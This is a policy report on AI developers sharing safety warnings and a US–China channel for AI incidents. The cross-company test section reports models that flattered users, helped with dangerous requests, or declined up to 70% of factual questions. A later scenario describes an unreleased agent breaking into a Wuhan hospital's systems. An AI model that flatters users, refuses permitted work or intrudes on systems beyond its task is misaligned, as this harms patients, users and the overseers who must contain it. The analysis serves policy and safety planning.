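Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when someone does it to another company's model on a large scale and against that company's terms of service. The three companies were pooling information that would help them detect such attempts, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

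Two months earlier, Anthropic had publicly accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Such indicators might include payment details or patterns of questions that recur across many accounts. Sharing them helps because someone trying to copy models can spread requests over several suppliers, so that each supplier sees only a small, unremarkable part of the activity.

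Warnings about copying are easier to share than jailbreaks because the companies have a common commercial interest. A cheaper copy takes customers from all three, and none of them is doing the copying. A company that reports being copied is complaining about someone else's conduct rather than admitting, as it would with a jailbreak, that its own safeguards failed. American officials also want to slow China's progress, so the companies have little reason to fear that the US government will punish them for cooperating.

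Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, also made a safety argument to a House subcommittee in June (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He explained that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. If the copier releases the student model openly, criminals can use it without interference. This is a real danger, but the companies would want to stop copying even if every copy were harmless, so the danger does not show that safety is their main motive.

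Joint action against suspected copiers can also harm legitimate customers. A small company that runs many automated queries for an honest reason might lose access to three leading suppliers because one of them flagged it. It would be safer for each supplier to check the evidence, make its own decision and give the customer a way to appeal.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran in-house safety tests on models the other had already released, and each relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies published separate reports on August 27.

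Anthropic mostly put the models in invented situations to see whether they would help with misuse, flatter users or act against the people in charge of them. It found o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning that it tended to agree with users when it shouldn't.

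OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more false claims. A company that tested only its own models might not have questioned its own balance between caution and helpfulness.

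The exercise had several limits. Each company had designed its tests around its own models, so a rival's model might have done badly because the set-up was unfamiliar. Because safeguards were relaxed for the tests, the results did not describe the products customers used. All the models were already on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the reports came out, so the tests could help with later models but could not prevent a bad release.

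The table compares this exercise with the two kinds of sharing through the Forum.

| | Forum warnings | Evidence of copying | Tests of each other's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Six members | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| What the companies exchange | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous capabilities | Signs of large-scale copying | Access to released models, and test results |
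| Can the receiver check it? | Often, by trying a jailbreak on its own model | Partly, by searching its own logs | Yes, by rerunning the scenarios |
| Main risk to the sender | Admitting a weakness | Wrongly accusing a customer | Bad publicity from a rival's findings |
| What the public learns | General descriptions | Mostly press reports | Two detailed reports |

The companies did this while competing fiercely. In early August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms, but said OpenAI could still use the models for benchmarking and safety tests. Other rivals could write this sensible distinction into their terms before a dispute starts.

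### Why companies hold back

One reason developers may not share warnings is to protect trade secrets. A warning detailed enough to be useful may reveal how the sender's classifiers work or what its next model can do. The Forum's limits on how shared information can be used reduce this risk, though the sender would struggle to prove that a rival had broken them. A company may also decide that it gains nothing by letting a competitor with the same flaw fix it first.

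Liability is another reason developers hesitate to warn each other. If a company warns its rivals about a flaw and a criminal exploits it a week later, the victim's lawyers can use the warning as proof that the company knew. California's lawsuit against OpenAI will heighten this fear. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to fix the flaw before telling others, even though attackers could use the same technique on a rival in the meantime.

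Companies also worry that a warning meant for engineers will count as a report to a regulator. Meserole asked for guidance on how agencies treat information that companies volunteer, including when the public could obtain it. He also asked what security information companies may share with each other under competition and export control law. Export law matters because American developers employ foreign nationals and Google DeepMind is based in London, so a warning about a dangerous capability may cross a border even if it stays within the Forum.

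### The 2015 Act as a precedent

Congress has already tried to remove similar fears about sharing information on ordinary cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set up a voluntary system for companies to share threat information with the government and each other, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains. The Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing if they follow its rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. It also exempts the sharing from competition law and exempts what companies give the government from public records requests. Regulators cannot use that information to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities.

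The Act clearly covers only some warnings about AI. An attempt to hack into a developer's servers and steal a model's weights is clearly a cybersecurity threat. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon is less clearly one, because it might not threaten the security of any computer system. The Act also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, so it might not cover someone who distilled a model by opening ordinary accounts and asking it millions of questions. This uncertainty supports Meserole's statement to Congress that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

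Companies also cannot be sure that the protection will last. The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not renew it until November 12. It lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). Congress passed another short extension in September. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, had blocked a long renewal because he wanted to address free speech concerns. Industry associations warned in July that Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, depended on the Act.

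The Act's latest extension runs until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend its protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A sharing agreement that a developer drafts now has to work even if the Act lapses.

The evidence that the Act increased useful sharing is mixed. Mondaq's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What* credits the Act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecoms networks. Companies worked with the FBI to contain the group, and information from the case went to 80 other countries. The sharing was valuable, but the companies might have done it without the Act.

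Other evidence is less favourable. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reported that the 2025 lapse appeared to have had little effect on how much data companies shared. Companies may have expected Congress to renew the law soon, so a permanent repeal could reduce sharing more. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, although the legal protections had not changed. Legal protection can remove one reason companies don't share warnings, but they also need to receive something useful in return.

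### Warning a rival and agreeing to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A warning about a jailbreak should rarely cause antitrust problems, because it is technical and leaves both companies free to compete. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission advised that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The exemption in the 2015 Act does not allow companies to fix prices, divide up markets, or exchange customer lists or plans for future competition.

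A message such as "this prompt makes our model write ransomware" is therefore fairly safe. A warning that "our model due in March can break into banks" is riskier because it reveals an unnecessary launch date. If the competitor replies "then let's both wait until June", the companies are agreeing to restrict what they sell, and customers could complain that they lost a better or cheaper product.

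An agreement among developers might violate antitrust law even if it was meant to improve safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court rejected this defence because antitrust law does not let competitors restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is harmful. Developers that agreed to train more slowly because racing is dangerous would face much the same objection.

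Developers could try to distinguish their case by arguing that a shared safety test helps customers compare products. Courts often allow industry standards for this reason. EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it can exempt one whose benefits reach consumers if the restriction is no greater than necessary. An agreement to publish the results of the same hacking test would be much easier to defend than an agreement to stop training for six months. A promise not to release any model that fails the test would fall between the two.

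The question became practical on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for embedded evaluators, which Anthropic could adopt on its own, as well as industry coordination on the pace of progress and cooperation between countries. Coordination on pace creates legal risk because it requires competitors to act together. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. If Meta stayed out, it could win customers from companies that slowed down, and any joint attempt by those companies to force it to join would add to their legal problems.

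Companies have lawful ways to slow AI development. Each can pause its own training without consulting the others, and they can jointly ask Congress for a rule that binds everyone. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against competition claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. An agreement on the pace of AI development might be harder to justify under a law meant to increase supply, but a government-supervised agreement would give the companies more protection than a private one.

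### Developers outside the Forum

In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum said it planned a trial of voluntary sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. In May, sharing was still limited to the six members. This excluded SpaceXAI, France's Mistral and the Chinese developers, although their models can have the same flaws as the members' models.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine developers on information sharing. Anthropic received a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-. The five developers outside the Forum, including xAI (now SpaceXAI), Mistral and DeepSeek, received a D or D-. But Meta, a Forum member, received a D+. The grade combines ten indicators and barely reflects how often a company warns its rivals, so it is a poor predictor of which outsiders would take part if invited.

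SpaceXAI and Mistral are the obvious first candidates for inclusion. Including Chinese companies would be much harder, because members use the Forum to detect copying by some of them, and a collection of working jailbreaks would help anyone who wanted to attack an American model. Members could instead send them a limited warning that gives the type of weakness, its severity and a possible fix, but not the prompts.

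A warning from a competitor would help less when the recipient makes open-weight models. OpenAI can add a new classifier to a model that runs on its own servers, but DeepSeek cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. A warning is most useful to an open-weight developer before release, when a rival is least likely to know what that developer is about to publish.

The Forum is also exploring how to share information with governments. Meserole recommended using the channels developers already have with CAISI and industry security groups instead of creating new ones. A government partner could pass a warning to a developer outside the Forum or add intelligence about who is using a jailbreak. Companies may hesitate to share warnings with a government because, as the Fable 5 case shows, it can take the product off the market the next day.

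Members could reduce that risk by sending urgent technical warnings to each other and to CAISI at the same time, with a severity rating and a named engineer who can answer questions. They would also need a written rule on which agencies may see a warning and how those agencies may use it. Without one, a company might share only warnings about flaws it has already fixed, because those seem safest to share.

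## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, through which the two governments would warn each other of serious AI incidents. They have published very little about how it will work. Such a warning is harder to send than one between American developers, who share a legal system and whose engineers often know each other. It could also matter more, because a government that mistakes an accident for an attack may retaliate.

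### What the two governments agreed

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials at talks in Manhattan on September 20. It would have covered AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls, which the two countries were already arguing about.

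President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House issued a fact sheet on the last day, and China's state news agency, Xinhua, published its own short account, *Urgent* (2026), the next day.

| | White House | Chinese government and Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | The same |
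| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI-related incidents |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese account kept the older term, and Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the new one. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, whereas the Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so a Chinese official who receives a notice of an "SI incident" might expect something much more alarming than a coding agent that accessed the wrong server.

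The two descriptions of the channel may also differ in scope. Bessent later spoke of each government telling the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The other description, "AI-related incidents", could also include an attack by criminals using a downloaded French model. Bessent's version is easier to operate because each government reports on companies in its jurisdiction, but it would miss many of the attacks that worry hospitals and banks.

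Both governments wanted to keep the agreement small, but for different reasons. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned afterwards that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

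China has long wanted the United Nations to lead on AI. At a press conference on September 28, a foreign journalist suggested that the new mechanism looked more like the American approach, which favours narrow safety warnings. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun did not answer that directly. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

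The two governments had held talks on AI before. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint statement. No second round followed. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts.

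Diplomats and national security staff led the Geneva talks, but the 2026 talks are part of the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement helps because trade negotiators meet often and can reach their presidents quickly. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could also interrupt the AI talks, and finance ministry staff do not normally take calls at night about computer intrusions.

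### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan in a speech in New York on November 10. His prepared remarks, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes at length, presented the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. China's public summary did not list testing or human control, so Beijing had not publicly accepted those parts of the American agenda.

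Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. In an NBC interview quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The next day he told reporters the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, noted that he gave no details of what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

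Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents both accounts. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but it is in writing, and officials in either country can consult it.

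The AI talks due in November were separate from the Shenzhen summit. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reported that the two sides had set the talks for November 27, with Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as the leads, and that their teams were settling the agenda in person and online. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion piece of November 24, also described the meeting as planned. Both articles predate the 27th, so they do not establish that the meeting took place. No threshold, contact list or other result from it is public. It is safest to conclude only that the two presidents have committed to a channel, though their governments may have gone further without disclosing it.

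### What a working channel needs

Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, gave VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, a sensible order for the work. Each government would first require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. They would also need a standard message format and rules on what the recipient may do with the information.

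China is further ahead on domestic reporting. The Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, issued cybersecurity incident reporting rules that took effect on November 1, 2025. They sort incidents into four grades and require network operators to report those in the top three. Operators of critical infrastructure must tell the police and the agency that oversees their sector within one hour. Most other companies have four hours to tell the regulator's provincial branch. Operators must report what happened, what they have done and the suspected cause, then send a full review within 30 days of dealing with the incident. These deadlines are far shorter than those in Europe or California.

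The Chinese rules define an incident by the damage to networks, data and services, so they cover incidents caused by AI agents as well as by people. But the duty to report falls mainly on the victim. A hospital in China has to report a break-in to its systems, but a Chinese developer whose agent broke into a hospital in Ohio has no equally clear duty to tell the Chinese government. China's 2023 rules on generative AI add a duty to report illegal content and illegal use by customers, but they barely cover an agent that behaves in unintended ways during a company's own test.

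The gap is wider in the United States. Only the California and New York laws require developers to report incidents, and California does not have to pass those reports on to the federal government.

| | United States | China | Agreed between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers to tell their government | State laws with high thresholds; voluntary at federal level | Fast duties on network operators; no clear duty for harm abroad | Left to each country |
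| Threshold for telling the other side | National security threats, in the September proposal | No published position | Nothing published |
| Named and staffed contacts | Bessent leads the talks; no public duty desk | He Lifeng leads the talks; no public duty desk | Nothing published |
| Message format | None published | A set list of contents for domestic reports | Nothing published |
| Secrecy | Confidential agreements and classified tests | Legal limits on giving data to foreign authorities | Nothing published |

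The channel needs a short list of facts that both governments have cleared in advance, because both countries' laws restrict what can be shared. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in the country to give data stored there to foreign police or courts without official approval. A hospital in China could not send its server logs to the FBI without that approval, even if it wanted help. An American company that sent Beijing technical details of a model's hacking methods might violate export controls.

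Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. He gave VOA the example of an AI-driven cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. Triolo suggested a much lower threshold, which an autonomous agent would meet by gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. That would have covered the Medicare break-in and the Hugging Face attack, had the victims been Chinese. It could also produce a notice every few days, now that OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations. The governments could handle this volume by sending alerts for immediate danger and a weekly list of other incidents.

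### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose a San Francisco developer is testing an unreleased agent and asks it to compare waiting times in Asian hospitals. The agent finds a flaw in the booking system of a large hospital in Wuhan, breaks in and damages a database that the emergency department also uses. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, January 12, 2027, which is 8 p.m. on Monday in Washington, the hospital's screens go blank. Ambulances take patients elsewhere for eight hours, but nobody dies.

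The Chinese part of the process works well at first. The hospital reports the incident by 10 a.m. if the authorities have designated it as critical infrastructure, and by 1 p.m. otherwise. Investigators find that the traffic came from rented servers in Virginia. They do not know whether the cause was a failed experiment, a criminal or the National Security Agency, which Chinese authorities accused in 2025 of attacking the country's national time service. An official who already believes that American spies attack civilian systems will find it easy to believe that they attacked the hospital too.

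Suppose the developer's monitoring raises an alarm at 8 p.m. in San Francisco, three hours after the failure, and engineers shut the agent down. Three hours is an optimistic assumption, given that Australia waited 84 days to hear about its Medicare portal. By midnight, the company knows that its model closed a hospital in China.

Today the case would stop here, because no American law requires the developer to tell the federal government. The break-in falls outside California's and New York's definitions for the same reasons as the one at the hospital in Lyon. A patient's death could require the company to report to both states, but neither state's office has any role in the channel to Beijing.

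A responsible company might still call CAISSI that night. Someone there would have to find an official with the authority to warn China, and the choice is not obvious because Bessent leads the dialogue, the Super Intelligence Force coordinates AI policy, and the State Department runs the embassy. These offices would also have to decide whether the incident qualifies, and the September proposal did not specify whose security counted. A hospital closure in Wuhan fits Chan's example but would hardly threaten American national security.

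If US officials decide to send a warning, they have no published number to call. The American embassy could call China's foreign ministry, but the official who answers may never have heard of the hospital. By now it is Tuesday afternoon in China, and rumours about an American attack may be circulating online.

A useful first message would be short. It could give the time of the intrusion, the server addresses, the name of the hospital and the time the agent stopped. It would say that, as far as anyone knew, the developer's test was the cause. It would also list any stolen passwords that the hospital should cancel and name an engineer on duty for the next 24 hours. The hospital's staff could check the times and addresses against their own logs in a few minutes. A match would show that the Americans were describing the right event, but it would not prove that nobody had ordered the attack.

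Someone in Beijing must then send the list of passwords to Wuhan, ask whoever is preparing a public accusation to wait, and reply to the Americans with any questions. The Americans would need to know whether China planned to publish their message. Without an agreed rule on publication, their lawyers might cut so much from the message that the hospital could not use it.

The developer could also write to the hospital directly, as OpenAI did with Services Australia. It should do so anyway, because the email would help with the repair. But a hospital administrator cannot assure the Chinese leadership that the incident was not an American operation. The administrator might also reasonably suspect that an email in English about stolen passwords was a fraud.

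The published accounts leave out a quicker route. The Chinese government knows about the failure within hours, long before most developers would. It could send Washington the server addresses and ask, "Is this one of yours?" American officials could then ask the cloud company that rented out the servers. Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the attacker in July only after comparing the credentials each held. Bessent has described a channel for announcing incidents, and the two governments should make sure they can also use it to ask questions.

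### What happened to earlier lines

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders exchanged letters through their embassies. Nikita Khrushchev's long message of October 26, which hinted at a settlement, took most of a day to reach President Kennedy in full because staff had to translate, encode and transmit it in parts. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled giving his telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. By October 28, Khrushchev was so worried about delay that he had Radio Moscow broadcast his agreement to withdraw the missiles.

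The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated, which reduced the risk of hasty remarks and interpreting errors. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Operators exchanged test messages every hour so that they would find faults before a crisis.

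Washington and Moscow first used their hotline in a serious crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, opened the exchange, and he and President Johnson sent about 20 messages in six days. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked the *USS Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson told Kosygin that aircraft from a carrier were heading for the ship to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders who saw the planes take off could have thought the United States was joining the war. The message is the closest historical match to an AI incident notice because it quickly explained a visible, alarming event before the other side drew its own conclusion.

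Later exchanges were less helpful. In December 1979 President Carter used the line to condemn the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The equipment worked, but the two leaders wanted opposite things. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, and Carter did not believe him.

In 1987 Washington and Moscow added nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange notices in standard formats about events such as missile launches. They agreed in 2013 to use the same connection for cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to send a warning about Russian interference in the American election. The centres are probably a better model for AI than the leaders' line, since trained staff handle routine notices all year without needing a president to take part.

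Crisis communication between the United States and China has worked less well. On April 1, 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls, and about 12 hours passed before he met one. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. The two countries set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, partly to avoid a repeat.

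That link did not solve the problem. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on February 4, 2023, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry said shooting down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had already cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives. The two militaries resumed senior contact only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

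American crisis calls to China can go unanswered partly because an officer who picks up speaks for the Communist Party, and he may have no instructions until its leaders have met. Beijing also sometimes withholds contact on purpose. Chinese officials have compared American crisis lines to a seat belt for a speeding driver. They argue that if the United States knows it can always explain itself afterwards, it will keep sending planes close to China's coast. Officials could raise the same objection to a channel for AI incidents, arguing that American companies would take less care to contain their agents if they could simply notify China after an escape.

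The Moscow link carried useful messages when both leaders feared that events would drag them into a war neither wanted. The calls of 2001 and 2023 came when China considered itself the injured party and saw silence as a way to show it. The Wuhan hospital case would resemble those two, with a Chinese victim and an American company at fault. It would help if the receiving desk could acknowledge a notice and pass on which passwords to cancel without the leaders' permission, even while the leaders were still angry.

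Regular use also helps, because staff learn whom to ask for. In November 2026 the two militaries held a crisis communication meeting in Washington and three days of maritime safety talks in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Neither meeting was a response to an emergency. Routine meetings can still be interrupted, as when China cancelled a maritime meeting of this kind in 2022, but they give both sides a practice to resume.

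### The case against the channel, and the reply

Sceptics' first objection is that the two countries have no common criteria for when to notify each other. Christopher LaRoche made this argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes, and added that they also lack a common understanding of how to respond. As a result, he argued, one might misread a technical event as an attack. Cold War officials agreed on what a missile launch was, but an AI incident could be anything from a crashed website to a disabled power grid, and a government that would rather stay silent can always decide that an event was too small to report.

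The intelligence services worry instead that a notice about the Wuhan hospital would show China that an unreleased American model can break into that kind of system, and roughly how fast its developer can detect the break-in. If the notice named the software flaw, Chinese spies could use it against other countries before anyone fixed it. The NSA might also want to keep the flaw secret for its own use. China would take a similar risk by replying, because its questions would reveal which attacks its investigators can trace.

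Each side also suspects the other's motives. Washington announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new rules also cover computing power that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Beijing could naturally conclude that American talk about safety is another way to hold China back. Americans fear that China will use the talks to learn about American models or to argue for relaxing export controls. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

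Supporters accept much of this criticism but reply that the channel needs very little trust. If an AI model takes down a Chinese hospital's computers, China already knows about the failure and has the logs. The United States could tell China who was responsible and what to switch off without describing how the model got in. Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details. McGuire himself thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

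The intelligence objection therefore supports short messages with agreed contents, but it is a poor reason to send none. The present agreement lacks triggers, a defect the two governments can fix with a page of examples. Suspicion of motives is harder to overcome. A government that falsely called a deliberate attack an accident would lose little the first time, and whether a message can be believable in such conditions is a general question about signalling. The balloon case also suggests that China might not answer a warning, however well the two sides had drafted the form.

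The experts VOA consulted had modest hopes for the November round. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". Melanie Sisson of Brookings would divide incidents into research accidents and deliberate attacks, and would send anything that touched nuclear command systems straight to both leaders. Her division is useful for planning, but nobody in Wuhan could tell on the day which of the two had happened, so the same desk would have to receive reports of both.

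Gilad Abiri's Caixin article calls for the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would prevent more harm than a good hotline, because most of the 2026 break-ins began with weak containment and poor monitoring. But this is a much bigger request, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation, so talks with China are unlikely to lead to requirements for American developers.

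### Unofficial talks and a shared vocabulary

Experts from the two countries have been discussing these problems for longer than their governments have, in meetings that diplomats call "track two" dialogues. The participants are academics, former officials and sometimes company staff, who can explore an idea without committing anyone to it. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since 2019. In 2023 staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva, with the knowledge of the American and Chinese governments.

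Leading scientists hold their own meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without approval or carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own. In Venice that September, the group called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, which is close to what an incident channel would require.

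The effect of unofficial dialogues on policy is hard to judge. Participants in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue had discussed human control over nuclear weapons for years before Biden and Xi endorsed it in 2024. Several of them had served in government or advised it, so they could easily pass on what they had heard. But officials had other reasons to reach the same position, and the United States had already adopted it as national policy in 2022. Unofficial dialogues have clearly produced written material that officials can use, including a working list of AI terms that the Brookings and Tsinghua group published in 2024.

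Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), proposes that the United States and China develop shared terms for the risks of AI. CICIR is a Beijing research institute with long-standing ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Because of these ties, Chinese officials are likely to read what its scholars write, but some Americans will distrust their work.

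The proposal has practical value because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese duty officer could read an American notice of an "AI safety incident", meant to describe an accident, as a notice of an "AI security incident", which might well be an attack. "Loss of control" is also ambiguous: it could mean that an agent ignored its instructions for an hour, or that nobody could switch it off.

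Worked examples would do more than a list of definitions to settle how serious an incident has to be before one government calls the other. An unofficial group could use the Wuhan hospital as an example, write the American notice and the Chinese reply in both languages, and have former officials from each country act on them in a timed exercise. Both governments could then see which words caused confusion and how long each step took, without having to admit that any of their own companies had closed a hospital.

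## Whether contact corrects misjudgements

Much of the case for channels rests on the claim that when two parties lose contact, their false beliefs about each other last longer and do more harm. This is true only if contact changes the listener's mind and the listener then acts more safely with a true belief than with a false one. Either step can fail. An American notice about the hospital in Wuhan, for example, would help only if Chinese officials believed it. Economists and political scientists have modelled both steps, and the Cold War provides cases to test them against.

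### Statements nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker whose goals differ from the listener's. In their model, which game theorists call cheap talk, the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it.

Suppose a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows the number. The government wants its estimate to match the truth. The developer wants the estimate to be higher than the truth by an amount b, which the government knows, because officials will interfere slightly less if they think a model is slightly safer. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the government's estimate and the one that side wants.

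Exact statements do not stay credible under these conditions. If the government believed them, a developer with a safety score of 0.50 and a b of 0.05 would announce 0.55. The government would learn to subtract 0.05, the developer would start announcing 0.60, and the numbers would soon be meaningless. Vague statements can remain informative because a developer that exaggerates has to claim a whole category higher, which may raise the government's estimate more than the developer wants.

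In equilibrium, the developer divides the scale into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true value. At each boundary it must be indifferent between the two neighbouring estimates, so each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals, the extra lengths add up to 2N(N − 1)b. Because the scale has length 1, the number of distinguishable messages is the largest N for which this total is below 1.

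If b is 0.05, three intervals need 0.6 of the scale and four would need 1.2, so the developer can use at most three messages. "Poor" covers 0 to 0.133, "fair" covers 0.133 to 0.467, and "good" covers 0.467 to 1. The government takes the middle of the interval as its estimate, which is 0.067 for "poor", 0.300 for "fair" and 0.733 for "good". A developer with a score of 0.40 would like an estimate of 0.45. The estimate for "fair" is 0.15 too low and the estimate for "good" is 0.283 too high, so the developer truthfully says "fair".

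If b is 0.25, even two intervals will not fit. The developer then sends the same message whatever the truth is, so the government learns nothing.

| Developer's bias (b) | Distinguishable messages | Government's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
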